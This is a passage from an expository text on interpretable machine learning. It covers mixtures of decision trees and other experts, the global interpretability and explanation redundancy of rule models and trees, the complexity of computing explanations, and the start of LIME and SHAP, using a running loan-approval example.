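*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) was the first to combine standard decision trees with a mixture of experts. It kept the ordinary tree learner, which picks one split at a time, and gave each training case a weight for how strongly it belongs to a given tree. The learner adds up these weights where it would normally count cases. This changes the Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a node is, which equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels. A node with two borrowers who repaid and two who didn't has an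 index of 0.5. If the first two have weights of 0.9 and 0.8 and the others 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted shares are 0.85 and 0.15, and the index drops to 0.255. The node is then already fairly pure for this tree, so splitting it would improve the tree less.

Vasic and colleagues used the model to copy neural networks that had learned to control simple simulated systems, and then used the copies to control those systems. Because the copies make the decisions, they count as models rather than explanations of the networks.

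In one of their examples, an agent in a square grid has to leave by the nearer side, going left below the diagonal and right above it. A single tree can only cut the grid parallel to its sides, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase. It needed 9 nodes for a 5-by-5 grid and 21 for a 10-by-10 grid. The mixture always needed 3, one for the gate and one for each of two experts without splits. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best mixture again had two experts without splits, so the whole controller was a single inequality in four measurements. It chose the same action as the neural network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a single tree of depth six.

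In these cases, the gate makes the whole decision, and the controllers are readable only because the gate is linear. The gate's linear form also made the controllers checkable. Vasic and colleagues translated the hard-gated CartPole controllers into logical formulas and used an automated theorem prover to confirm that each one kept the pole near upright for ten steps under simplified physics. The proofs took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight.

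The hard version usually performed about as well as the soft one, because training tends to push one gate value close to 1. The exception was a task that resembles a gymnast swinging on a bar, where the soft mixtures performed the task better and matched the original network more closely.

### Training a Mixture of Decision Trees

Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, adapted this design for people who want to read the model. The user sets the number of trees and their maximum depth, and training starts from random gate weights. The gate and the trees depend on each other, since good regions require good trees and the reverse. The algorithm therefore improves them in turn, following a general scheme called expectation-maximization:

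1. Compute the gate values $g_{ij}$ of every case $i$ for every tree $j$, using the softmax.
2. Train each tree on all the cases, with the gate values as weights.
3. Record each tree's confidence $c_{ij}$, which is the probability it assigns to the true label of case $i$.
4. Combine gate values and confidences into an expectation $E_{ij}$, which is the share of case $i$ that tree $j$ ought to have.
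5. Move the gate weights so that the gate values come closer to these shares, and return to step 1.

The formula in step 4 is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_k g_{ik}\,c_{ik}}.$$

Brüggenjürgen and colleagues work through a case with three trees:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Confidence in the true label | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
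| Expectation (product divided by 0.93) | 0.753 | 0.194 | 0.054 |
| Change wanted | +0.053 | −0.006 | −0.046 |

The products add up to 0.93, the average probability that the three trees give the true label, weighted by the gate. A tree's share of a case grows only if the probability it gives is above this average. Tree 2 gives the true label a probability of 0.9, but its share shrinks slightly because tree 1 does better and already has most of the weight.

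The expectations can't simply replace the gate, since computing them requires the true label, which nobody has for a new applicant. The gate has to predict the shares from the features alone. In step 5, the algorithm therefore fits a linear regression to the wanted changes and adds a fraction of its coefficients to the gate weights:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert (E_i - G_i) - x_i^{\top}\beta \right\rVert^2, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\hat\beta.$$

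$E_i$ and $G_i$ are the rows of expectations and gate values for case $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The regression has a direct solution, so the update is fast. But the update is a compromise, because the same few weights determine the gate values for thousands of cases. If Chloe's gate values should shift towards tree B but those of most similar applicants should shift towards tree A, the update will shift hers towards A too.

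The gate's boundaries are soft during training, which gives the trees more data. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the user's stopping criterion is met. The gate then becomes hard, meaning that only the tree with the highest gate value labels each new case.

### A gate that fits on a plot

A linear gate over 27 features is still hard to follow because every boundary depends on all 27. The main addition by Brüggenjürgen and colleagues is a gate that uses only two features, though the trees can still use all 27.

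With two features, anyone can draw the gate as a map. The loan gate would have history on one axis and debt on the other, with a straight line separating tree A's region from tree B's. A loan officer marks an applicant on the map and uses the tree for the region where the point falls. If the point is very close to the line, the plot may be too coarse to read, and the officer has to compute the scores.

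The user can pick two familiar features for the gate or let the software choose them with a measure of feature importance. This choice limits which regions are possible. Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the gate's input strongly influences how the original neural version divides up the task. A lender that gave the gate age and postcode would get different regions, and probably different trees, from one that gave it history and debt.

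### Results on eight datasets

Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tested mixtures of three trees of depth two on eight public datasets, with true labels as the target. The table gives the accuracy on unseen cases.

| Dataset | Mixture, two-feature gate | Mixture, full gate | One tree, depth 4 | Forest of 3 trees, depth 2 | Forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (age group) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
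| Banknotes (real or forged) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cars (quality) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Contraceptive method | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Iris (species) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Steel plates (defect) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Students (exam result) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

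The steel data, which cover seven kinds of defect, suit the mixture best. The mixture with the two-feature gate classifies 68% of plates correctly, seven points more than a single tree of depth four. It has at most 21 tree nodes, while the single tree can have 31. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues needed a single tree with 39 nodes to reach 68% even on the training data. The large forest is ten points more accurate than the mixture, but its hundred deep trees are too many for a person to read.

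On the student data, single trees outperform the mixtures at every depth tested, and the best tree, at depth three, scores 0.51. The mixture with the two-feature gate scores 0.58 on the training data but only 0.45 on new students. It probably fitted noise, since the data has 49 columns and only 666 students.

The two-feature gate scores within about two points of the full gate on five datasets, but loses ten points on the cars dataset. All the features there are categories, which the software turns into 21 yes-or-no columns. A gate that sees only two of these columns can distinguish at most four kinds of car, which gives it little information for choosing a tree.

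Averaged over the eight datasets, the mixture with the two-feature gate scores 0.76, the single tree of depth four 0.75 and the large forest 0.80. The comparison favoured the mixture, because Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tuned its settings with 500 search trials per dataset and reported the average of the ten best, while the single trees and forests ran with the software's default settings. They argue that tuning the single trees would also have been unfair, since the trees inside the mixture use defaults too. But the search still adapted the mixture to each dataset, which could easily explain its one-point average lead over the single tree. It is less likely to explain the seven-point lead on the steel dataset.

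### Experts of different kinds

A gate can also choose among models of different types. In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) kept the linear gate and the regression update but used three kinds of expert: a shallow decision tree, a linear support vector machine, and quadratic discriminant analysis. The support vector machine separates two labels with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases. Quadratic discriminant analysis describes the cases with each label by their average and their spread in every direction, which produces curved boundaries. A tree needs many splits to approximate a sloping line or an ellipse.

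The training steps resemble those for trees. The main difference is that support vector machines output a distance from the boundary, which the algorithm first converts into a probability. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that, for any learning rate between 0 and 2, the gate update never lowers the part of the training objective that depends on the gate. The proof uses nothing specific to support vector machines, so it also applies to a mixture of trees. However, it doesn't cover the experts' own training. A tree learner that picks splits greedily can return a worse tree than in the previous round, so the whole model isn't guaranteed to improve steadily.

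The model was tested on eight synthetic datasets with known shapes. The accuracies below are for the better of two tree depths, and the last column shows the expert that most often had the highest gate value.

| Dataset | Forest | Mixture of trees | Mixed experts | Most used expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping rings | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Tree, 75% |
| Rotated slabs | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | Tree, 63% |
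| Line with a kink | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Quadratic, 42% |
| Blob inside a ring | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Quadratic, 56% |
| Two stretched clouds | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | Quadratic, 100% |
| Four stretched clouds | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 | Quadratic, 100% |
| Nested clouds | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Quadratic, 70% or 100% |
| Radial sectors | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | Quadratic, 100% |

The gains of three to five points over the mixture of trees all occur where the quadratic expert classified every case, so they show that quadratic discriminants suit stretched clouds and sectors, but not that mixing experts helps. Where several experts classified cases, the gain was at most one point.

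The scoring adds to the problem. When one expert has the highest gate value in more than 90% of cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also train that expert alone and report the better of the two test accuracies. Choosing the higher score tends to overstate performance, and the forest and the mixture of trees had no second score to choose from. This rule applied to all the datasets with the larger gains.

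It also applied to two of the eight real datasets. One was the Adult data, where the task is to predict income from census records and the support vector machine handled 90.2% of cases. The mixed model's accuracy there was 0.850, compared with 0.849 for the mixture of trees. On all eight real datasets, the two differ by no more than one point when each uses its better depth. Unlike the 2022 test, this one used the same fixed settings throughout, so tuning can't account for the result. The extra kinds of expert have therefore made little difference to accuracy on real data.

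They make the model harder to read. The prediction is a soft average over all the experts, so the percentages in the table show how often each expert had the largest weight, but the others may still have changed the label. The experts can also be large. On a sonar dataset with 60 measurements, the quadratic expert had the largest weight in 67% of cases. It uses 1,830 numbers to describe the spread for each label, one for every measurement and every pair of measurements. Even a statistician who recognizes the form of such a model can't check a prediction by reading it.

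Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using the gate more modestly, as a diagnostic. If one expert dominates, a simpler model of that type may be enough. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues had similarly seen that a mixture of trees usually shrinks to a single tree if one tree can represent the data well. But an expert can also dominate by an accident of training, and no established test distinguishes the two cases.

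### Interpretable Mixture of Experts

Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, took a different route to training. They require experts whose outputs change smoothly, so that one procedure can adjust the gate and the experts at the same time. Their experts are linear models or soft decision trees, in which each node sends a case partly down both branches. Their single-level version has one gate, which they call the assignment module, and it picks a single expert for each prediction. (A hierarchical version can also hand cases to a black box.)

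Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}.$$

The prediction loss compares each expert with the true value separately. For a numerical target $y$ and experts $f_j$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log \sum_j g_j(x)\,\frac{e^{-(y-f_j(x))^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

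Suppose the true value is 10, two experts predict 5 and 15, and the gate weighs them equally. Their average is right, but the loss is 13.4, compared with 0.9 if both had predicted 10. Errors that cancel out in the average therefore still increase the loss. This matters because only one of the experts will make the prediction later.

The utilization loss discourages leaving some experts unused. With two experts and the setting used in the experiments, it is 0.24 for an even split, 0.27 for a split of 80 to 20, and 0.32 if one expert gets everything. The loss therefore rises only slightly for uneven use and more when an expert is never used. The diversity loss encourages experts to give different outputs, although its weight was zero on several of the tabular datasets. The smoothness loss applies to time-ordered data and penalizes sudden changes of expert between consecutive time steps. The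 last loss trains the gate to predict the target itself, so that it learns which features matter.

The experts specialize during this joint training. The algorithm then freezes them and trains only the gate on the prediction loss, so that the gate learns to choose among the final experts.

### A linear gate or a neural one

The gate in this design can be a linear model or a neural network. Ismail and colleagues compared the two, each choosing among 20 experts, on daily sales records from 1,115 Rossmann stores. They measured the root mean squared error in predicted sales, so lower values are better.

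| Gate | Experts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | One linear model | 1,499 |
| None | One soft tree | 1,181 |
| Linear | 20 linear models | 1,299 |
| Linear | 20 soft trees | 821 |
| Neural | 20 linear models | 671 |
| Neural | 20 soft trees | 548 |
| None | One neural network | 458 |

Replacing the linear gate with a neural one cuts the error by 48% for linear experts and by 33% for soft trees. Both versions use the same kind of experts, so most of the improvement comes from the gate, which a person can't read. With a linear gate, the whole model is a set of formulas and a comparison of scores that determines which formula applies. With a neural gate, a reader can check the formula behind a prediction but can't tell why the gate chose it over the other 19. Ismail and colleagues suggest explaining the assignments with post-hoc methods, which brings back the reliance on post-hoc explanation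 that the readable experts were supposed to avoid.

Their small experiment shows how this can go wrong. They built a dataset with three groups of cases, where the output equals the first feature in the first group, the second in the second and the third in the third. Both gates sent most cases from each group to a separate expert. With the linear gate, each expert put its highest weight on the right feature, but with the neural gate, the first group's expert put its highest weight on the second feature.

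Another, less obvious obstacle for readers of the sales model is that its gate also takes the experts' latest errors as inputs, so an analyst retracing a decision needs a record of how all 20 experts performed the day before. The gate uses these errors because an expert that did well yesterday will probably do well today. Without these inputs, the error of the linear version rises from 1,299 to 1,339.

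A linear gate sometimes does as well as a neural one. In predicting FICO credit scores from applicants' records, the version with a linear gate and two soft trees had an error of 3.37, and the one with a neural gate had 3.38. A single regression model had an error of 4.34 and a neural network 3.32, so the readable gate with two trees closed most of the gap between them.

Ismail and colleagues tested linear gates with two or three linear experts on three classification tasks. The AUC was 0.860 for predicting which customers would leave a telecom company, 0.999 for detecting breast cancer and 0.980 for detecting credit-card fraud. On the same tasks, a single regression model scored 0.849, 0.995 and 0.975, and a neural network scored 0.851, 0.997 and 0.980. The scores for the other models come from earlier publications, so differences this small could reflect how each team split its data. The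 breast cancer dataset also has only 569 cases, and the single regression model is already nearly perfect on it.

### Readable gates over unreadable experts

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite, combining a gate that people can follow with experts that are neural networks. People sort the features into named groups, and each expert receives only its own group. All groups stay active during training. At prediction time, the gate drops every group whose gate value is below a threshold, and the model takes a weighted sum of the remaining experts' outputs.

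The gate therefore divides the columns of the table, whereas a Mixture of Decision Trees divides the rows. A lender could group its features into repayment record, current debt and account age. Ben might then learn that the model refused him based on his current debt alone. This would be literally true, because the model never used the other groups. He still wouldn't learn what level of debt would get him approved, because a neural network turns his debts into a prediction, and for this reason InterpretCC is not a two-level rule model.

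The grouped model's accuracy is close to that of an ordinary network. Swamy and colleagues predicted which students would pass four online courses, grouping 45 features in three ways. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight, averaged 75.6% with groups taken from ten research papers, 77.6% with groups based on learning patterns such as effort and regularity, and 78.1% with groups proposed by the language model GPT-4. A network without groups averaged 76.7%. On breast cancer data with three groups of ten features, the grouped model reached 94.9%, compared with 89.7% for the network without groups.

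A group's name can mislead, however. In a test on news articles, Swamy and colleagues sorted words into ten library subjects, and the gate activated "Language" far more often than some of the other groups. They suspect this group had collected the words that didn't fit any subject well. A reader who saw that an article's label depended on "Language" would probably misunderstand why the article got that label.

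## What can a reader learn from the whole model?

A group's name or an expert's formula explains at most one prediction at a time. Global interpretability is more demanding, since it also covers applicants the lender has never seen. A reader who understands a whole model should be able to do four things:

- predict the label of any case
- list every way to get a refusal
- check whether a feature ever affects decisions about a given group
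- find what would change a decision

According to Upadhya and Cohen, this is possible because the model has few features and parts, and a person can interpret each part separately and trace how the model reaches a decision.

### Four tasks on the loan model

The loan table's tests on history, debt and missed payments divide all applicants into 12 kinds. With the default set to refusal, each kind gets the following label:

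| Applicant | Debt up to 40% | Debt of 40% to 60% | Debt above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years, no missed payment | Approve (A1) | Refuse (default) | Refuse (A2) |
| Under 5 years, missed payment | Refuse (default) | Refuse (default) | Refuse (A2) |
| 5 years or more, no missed payment | Approve (B1) | Approve (B1) | Refuse (default) |
| 5 years or more, missed payment | Approve (B1) | Approve (B1) | Refuse (B2) |

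Predicting a label is easy. Someone with a 6-year history, a debt of 55% and a missed payment gets the loan under B1.

Listing every way to a refusal takes more work, because the default produces four of the seven kinds of refusal and doesn't state its conditions. Grouping the seven kinds leaves three grounds, and the model refuses anyone who meets at least one of them:

- debt above 60%
- a history under 5 years and debt above 40%
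- a history under 5 years and a missed payment

To check whether a feature matters to a group, a reader has to look at its effect as well as its place in the rules. Rule B2 includes missed payments, but they never change a decision about someone with a long credit history, because the default refuses everyone in that group with a debt above 60%. If the lender changed the default to approval, missed payments would matter for that group. Age is not in the table, so it has no direct effect, but young people tend to have short credit histories and so mostly face the stricter A rules.

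Chloe (3-year history, 50% debt, no missed payment) can change the decision by paying her debt down to 40% or waiting two years. Waiting alone won't help Ben, whose debt is 70%.

If the table is a surrogate with 90% fidelity, these answers can be wrong about an entire kind of applicant that makes up as much as a tenth of the cases.

### What nesting saves

Suppose a model has three regions with two outer predicates each, and each region has four inner rules of two predicates. The nested form has 6 outer and 24 inner predicates, 30 in total. The flat form has 12 rules of four predicates, or 48. For $r$ regions with $a$ outer predicates and $m$ rules of $b$ predicates each, the saving is

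$$rm(a+b) - r(a+mb) = ra(m-1).$$

Nesting saves predicates only when rules share an outer condition, so it saves none if each region has only one rule. In the loan table, which has two rules per region, it saves just 2 of 10 predicates.

The two-level form saves more work for someone checking a single case. If the regions can't overlap, the reader needs at most 6 outer predicates to find the region and 8 inner ones to determine the label, compared with 48 in the flat form.

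The two forms are equally expressive, so nesting saves only reading effort, and BETA and MUSE do not reward that saving. Lakkaraju and Caruana's predicate count includes the outer condition again for every rule, so the nested model above scores 48, the same as 12 rules with 12 different outer conditions. The search favours shared outer conditions only because the number of outer conditions is capped.

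### What the outer level costs

A gate can add far more to read than a few if-conditions do. In the Mixture of Decision Trees by Brüggenjürgen and colleagues, a gate over the 27 features of the steel data has 28 weights for each tree, one per feature and a constant, or 84 for three trees. Adding the same amount to every tree's score doesn't change which tree scores highest, so one tree's weights can be fixed at zero, as in the loan gate, where tree A always scores 0. This leaves 56 free weights. The three trees together have 21 nodes, only 9 of them tests, so most of the model's numbers are in the gate.

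A two-feature gate has 9 weights, 6 of them free. Upadhya and Cohen make the same distinction for trees whose splits combine several features, saying that people can plot a split on two features but that splits on more are hard to reason about.

Even when the gate is small, the reader has to combine the two levels. The loan gate chooses tree B if the applicant's history in years exceeds a tenth of the debt percentage. If the trees apply the A and B rules, tree A's debt limit is 40% and tree B's is 60%. For an applicant with a history of five and a half years and a debt of 54%, the gate chooses tree B, which grants the loan. At 56%, the gate chooses tree A, which refuses it. The effective limit for this applicant is therefore 55%, which appears in neither tree.

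### Readable trees behind an opaque gate

Suppose a neural network replaces the loan gate. Once the network has sent Ana to tree B, she can still see that B approved her because her debt is at most 60%. But the only way to find out which applicants will go to tree B is to run the network on each of them. The network may also use missed payments, or a feature that neither tree uses, to assign applicants to the lenient tree.

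A reader can rely only on conclusions that hold in every tree. Both loan trees refuse debts above 60% and approve debts up to 40% without a missed payment, so the lender can promise these outcomes whatever the gate does. All other decisions depend on the gate. Chloe knows that paying her debt down to 40% would get her the loan, but she can't find out whether waiting would.

Such checks are still useful. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues point out that, where errors are dangerous, human experts can use a readable model to rule out certain predictions. If no leaf in any tree gives a certain label, the model can't predict that label, whichever tree a hard gate chooses. With 20 submodels (experts), as in the sales models of Ismail and colleagues, few conclusions are likely to hold for all of them. A reader can then interpret the model only locally, by following the chosen expert for a single prediction,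 and can't see why the gate chose it.

### Limits of reading the rules

Even when the outer level is readable, two rules can give the same person different labels. Suppose the lender adds a rule that refuses everyone with a long history and a missed payment. Someone with an 8-year history, a debt of 30% and a missed payment now satisfies both this rule and B1, which have different labels. BETA breaks such ties using agreement rates, which the printed rules don't show, and new data may change which rule has the higher rate. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reports that well-known toolkits learn rule models with such conflicts and other flaws. It also links the absence of these flaws to explanations that are easy to compute.

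Readers may also wrongly apply a conclusion from one region to another. An officer who learned from the B rules that missed payments don't matter would be wrong about new borrowers. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues accept this as a drawback but argue that a single short tree may mislead people more by oversimplifying the whole dataset. Their argument is strongest when the regions follow different patterns. When regions share a pattern, readers have to learn it twice, as with the two loan rules on debts above 60%.

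A rule is also only as clear as the features it uses. On the steel data, the gate's plot has plate thickness on one axis and "Log_Y_Index" on the other, which means little to anyone who doesn't know how it was computed. The rules for FICO applicants in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial test an external risk score that summarizes other risk markers, so an applicant can check the threshold but not what went into the score.

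A model's size also affects how much of it a reader can take in. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend two to five trees of at most seven nodes each, citing the psychological hypothesis that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Five such trees can have up to 35 nodes, so the recommendation suits someone who reads one tree for one case better than someone who compares all the regions. A MUSE explanation at its cap of 20 rules, with ten predicates in each, would contain 200 predicates.

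### Redundant tests in tree paths

Even a model small enough to read in full doesn't always give good reasons for its decisions. Under rule A2, the lender refuses Ben because his history is under 5 years and his debt is above 60%. But the model refuses everyone with debt above 60%, so telling Ben about his history wrongly suggests that a longer one might have helped.

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees its label, whatever the other features are. Ben's debt is a sufficient reason by itself. The condition on length of history in rule A1 is similarly redundant, since a debt of at most 40% and no missed payment lead to approval at any length of history.

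Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, showed that paths in decision trees commonly include tests the prediction doesn't need. In one example, a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, produced by a tool that searches for optimal sparse trees, has a path with five tests: the top right and bottom right squares hold an x, and the centre, top left and bottom left squares don't. The two x's on the right already guarantee the tree's prediction, so the other three tests are redundant. In a published tree for predicting reoffending, one path tests prior offences, age and juvenile crimes, although the first two determine the prediction. A defendant who saw this path would wrongly conclude that the juvenile record had affected the prediction.

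Izza and colleagues also trained trees on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths had at least one redundant feature with one learning tool and 46.9% with another. In published optimal sparse trees, the share was between 55% and 75%. Often, only a modest share of the features on each path was redundant. On a lending dataset, 73% of one tree's 23 paths had redundant features, but on average only a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. For some harder problems that need deep trees, paths had more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

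A better learning algorithm can't always prevent a tree's paths from including tests that aren't needed to explain the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one at a time, so an applicant with only the last sign follows a path of ten tests, even though that sign alone is enough for refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that every exact tree for such a function has a path like this. A decision set would need only ten rules, each with one predicate.

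A simple algorithm can remove the redundancy, however. It drops one feature from the path and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different label. It puts the feature back only if the case could, then moves on to the next one. For Ben, the algorithm can drop history because both branches still lead to refusal, but it must keep debt because he could otherwise reach a leaf labelled approval.

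### Why refusals are harder to explain than approvals

Rule sets avoid the long paths of trees, but one outcome can be harder to explain than the other. If a rule set lists only the grounds for approval, one satisfied rule explains an approval, but explaining a refusal requires showing that every rule failed. Yu and colleagues raised this objection, and *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) examines the problem.

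If a model has three approval rules with three conditions each, all on different yes-or-no features, a sufficient reason for refusal needs one failed condition from each rule. There are $3^3 = 27$ such reasons, each with three conditions. With 20 rules of two conditions each, an approval needs at most two conditions, but a refusal needs 20, and there are more than a million possible combinations.

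Cooper and colleagues therefore call a family of models interpretable only if every decision, positive or negative, has a sufficient reason with at most some fixed number $k$ of features. For yes-or-no features, this means that both approval and refusal can be written as sets of rules with at most $k$ conditions each. They prove that at most $k^k$ rules are then enough for either label, however many features the data has. Short reasons for every decision thus limit the size of the whole model, but the limit is useful only for small $k$, since it grows from 27 rules for $k=3$ to 3,125 for $k=5$.

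A tree of depth $k$ always passes this test, because no path checks more than $k$ conditions. Some short rule sets also pass, even though the equivalent trees are deeper. For example, if a model has two approval rules, each with two conditions, and all four conditions use different features, then two failed conditions, one from each rule, explain any refusal. A standard tree learner needed a depth of four to represent the same function.

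Nesting can also keep the explanation of a refusal short. Suppose the regions in the earlier three-region model don't overlap and all 12 inner rules lead to approval. Any refusal can then be explained with 6 predicates, made up of the two outer predicates that define the region and one failed predicate from each of its four rules. With 12 unrelated flat rules, an explanation could require 12 predicates, one for each rule.

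Writing rules for refusal as well as approval, as in the loan table, helps only if the refusal rules cover the refused cases. Chloe was refused but matches none of them. A history under 5 years and a debt above 40% are together sufficient reason for her refusal, but no rule contains this combination, so someone has to work it out.

### How hard explanations are to compute

For larger models, a computer has to do this work. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for trees, in a slightly more general form, linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no features. In the table, "efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

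| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the label? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the label? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Efficient | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many cases get a positive label? | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

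No known algorithm efficiently solves all instances of any problem whose label in the table ends in "complete", and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks. One question is harder for trees than for linear models, and one is easier. The third row is compatible with the fast algorithm of Izza and colleagues, because that algorithm finds a reason from which no feature can be removed, which isn't necessarily the smallest reason.

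Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that rule sets are in some respects harder to explain than trees. A reader can tell whether a tree gives everyone the same label just by looking at its leaves. Answering the same question for a decision set can require checking many combinations of features, because several rules may together cover everyone even though no single rule does. Two-level decision sets include flat ones as a special case, so they have the same worst cases.

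A linear gate combines the difficulties of linear models and trees. With two trees that have no splits, the mixture is a linear model, so counting its positive cases is already #P-complete. With three such trees, the gate can encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up exactly to a target. The gate selects one tree if the sum is too high, another if it is too low, and the third only if it equals the target. If only the third tree approves anyone, deciding whether the model approves anyone is NP-complete. This worst case requires many yes-or-no features. For the 27 numerical features of the steel data, a standard solver could answer the question easily. A two-feature gate avoids the problem because its regions are simple shapes on a plot.

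Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that selecting a sufficient set of features for all cases is harder than for one case in linear models, but easier in trees and neural networks. Part of the reason is that certain global explanations are unique. In the loan model, for example, the only features that can change anyone's decision are history, debt and missed payments. A single decision may have several competing reasons, so the algorithm has to search among them.

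Tree ensembles fall between single trees and neural networks in how hard they are to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that, for a fixed number of trees, efficient algorithms exist for every question it studies except finding the smallest sufficient reason. But the running time grows steeply with the number of trees, so these algorithms may be impractical for an ensemble of several hundred.

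These results concern the worst case for large models. The loan table has only 12 kinds of applicant, so a person can answer every question about it by hand. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A linear model with a thousand weights does well by that measure, yet few people could make sense of it.

### The case for simple models

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) defends models that are interpretable by design on the grounds that their explanations follow the same logic as their predictions. People can therefore scrutinize a decision, correct the model or override it. Much of this case still holds despite the redundancy results, because a tree path guarantees its label even if some of its tests are unnecessary, whereas a surrogate may give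 a different label from the black box.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if the standard is short explanations read directly from their paths. But their algorithm removed the redundancy from a whole tree in an average of 0.06 seconds with one learning tool and 0.29 seconds with the other. They present it as an addition to tree learners that shortens explanations while keeping them exact.

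A lender that uses such a program still relies on a second method after training, as it would with a black box, but people can check the result against a small model. To confirm that his debt alone explains his refusal, Ben only has to see that neither region approves anyone with a debt above 60%. The same check for a neural network is coNP-complete.

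## How do feature attributions explain a black box, and how faithful are they?

A lender that uses an ensemble of several hundred trees has no rules for Ben to check, so it usually gives him an attribution, which is a score for each feature. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, compute these scores by changing an applicant's features and recording how the black box's output changes. They can therefore explain any model that accepts new inputs, even if its workings are secret.

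### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs around one case:

1. Describe the case with yes-or-no components, such as "has low debt".
2. Create thousands of variants by switching off random components.
3. Run the black box on each variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
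5. Choose a small number of components and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

If $f$ is the black box, $g$ the linear model, $x$ the case and $D$ a measure of distance, the fit minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights fall, and the user has to choose it.

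Suppose the lender's black box happens to treat new borrowers exactly as rule A1 does. It approves those with a debt of at most 40% and no missed payment (output 1) and refuses the rest (output 0). Ella has a debt of 30% and no missed payment, so it approves her. Switching off her low debt raises it to 50%, and switching off her clean record adds a missed payment. Of the four possible variants, the black box approves only the unchanged one. The fitted scores depend on how much less a variant counts for each component switched off:

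| Weight per component switched off | Score of low debt | Score of clean record | Constant | Linear model's output for Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Falls to a half | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.44 | 0.89 |
| Falls to a tenth | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.83 | 0.99 |

The rule and the applicant are the same in every row, but the scores nearly double. The linear model also never quite reproduces the black box's output of 1 for Ella.

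With 30 components there are about a billion variants, so LIME works from a random sample, and a second sample gives somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and showing the user the result.

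### Shapley values by hand

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ have the case's values and the others vary as they do in a background dataset. With $F$ as the set of all features, feature $i$ gets the score

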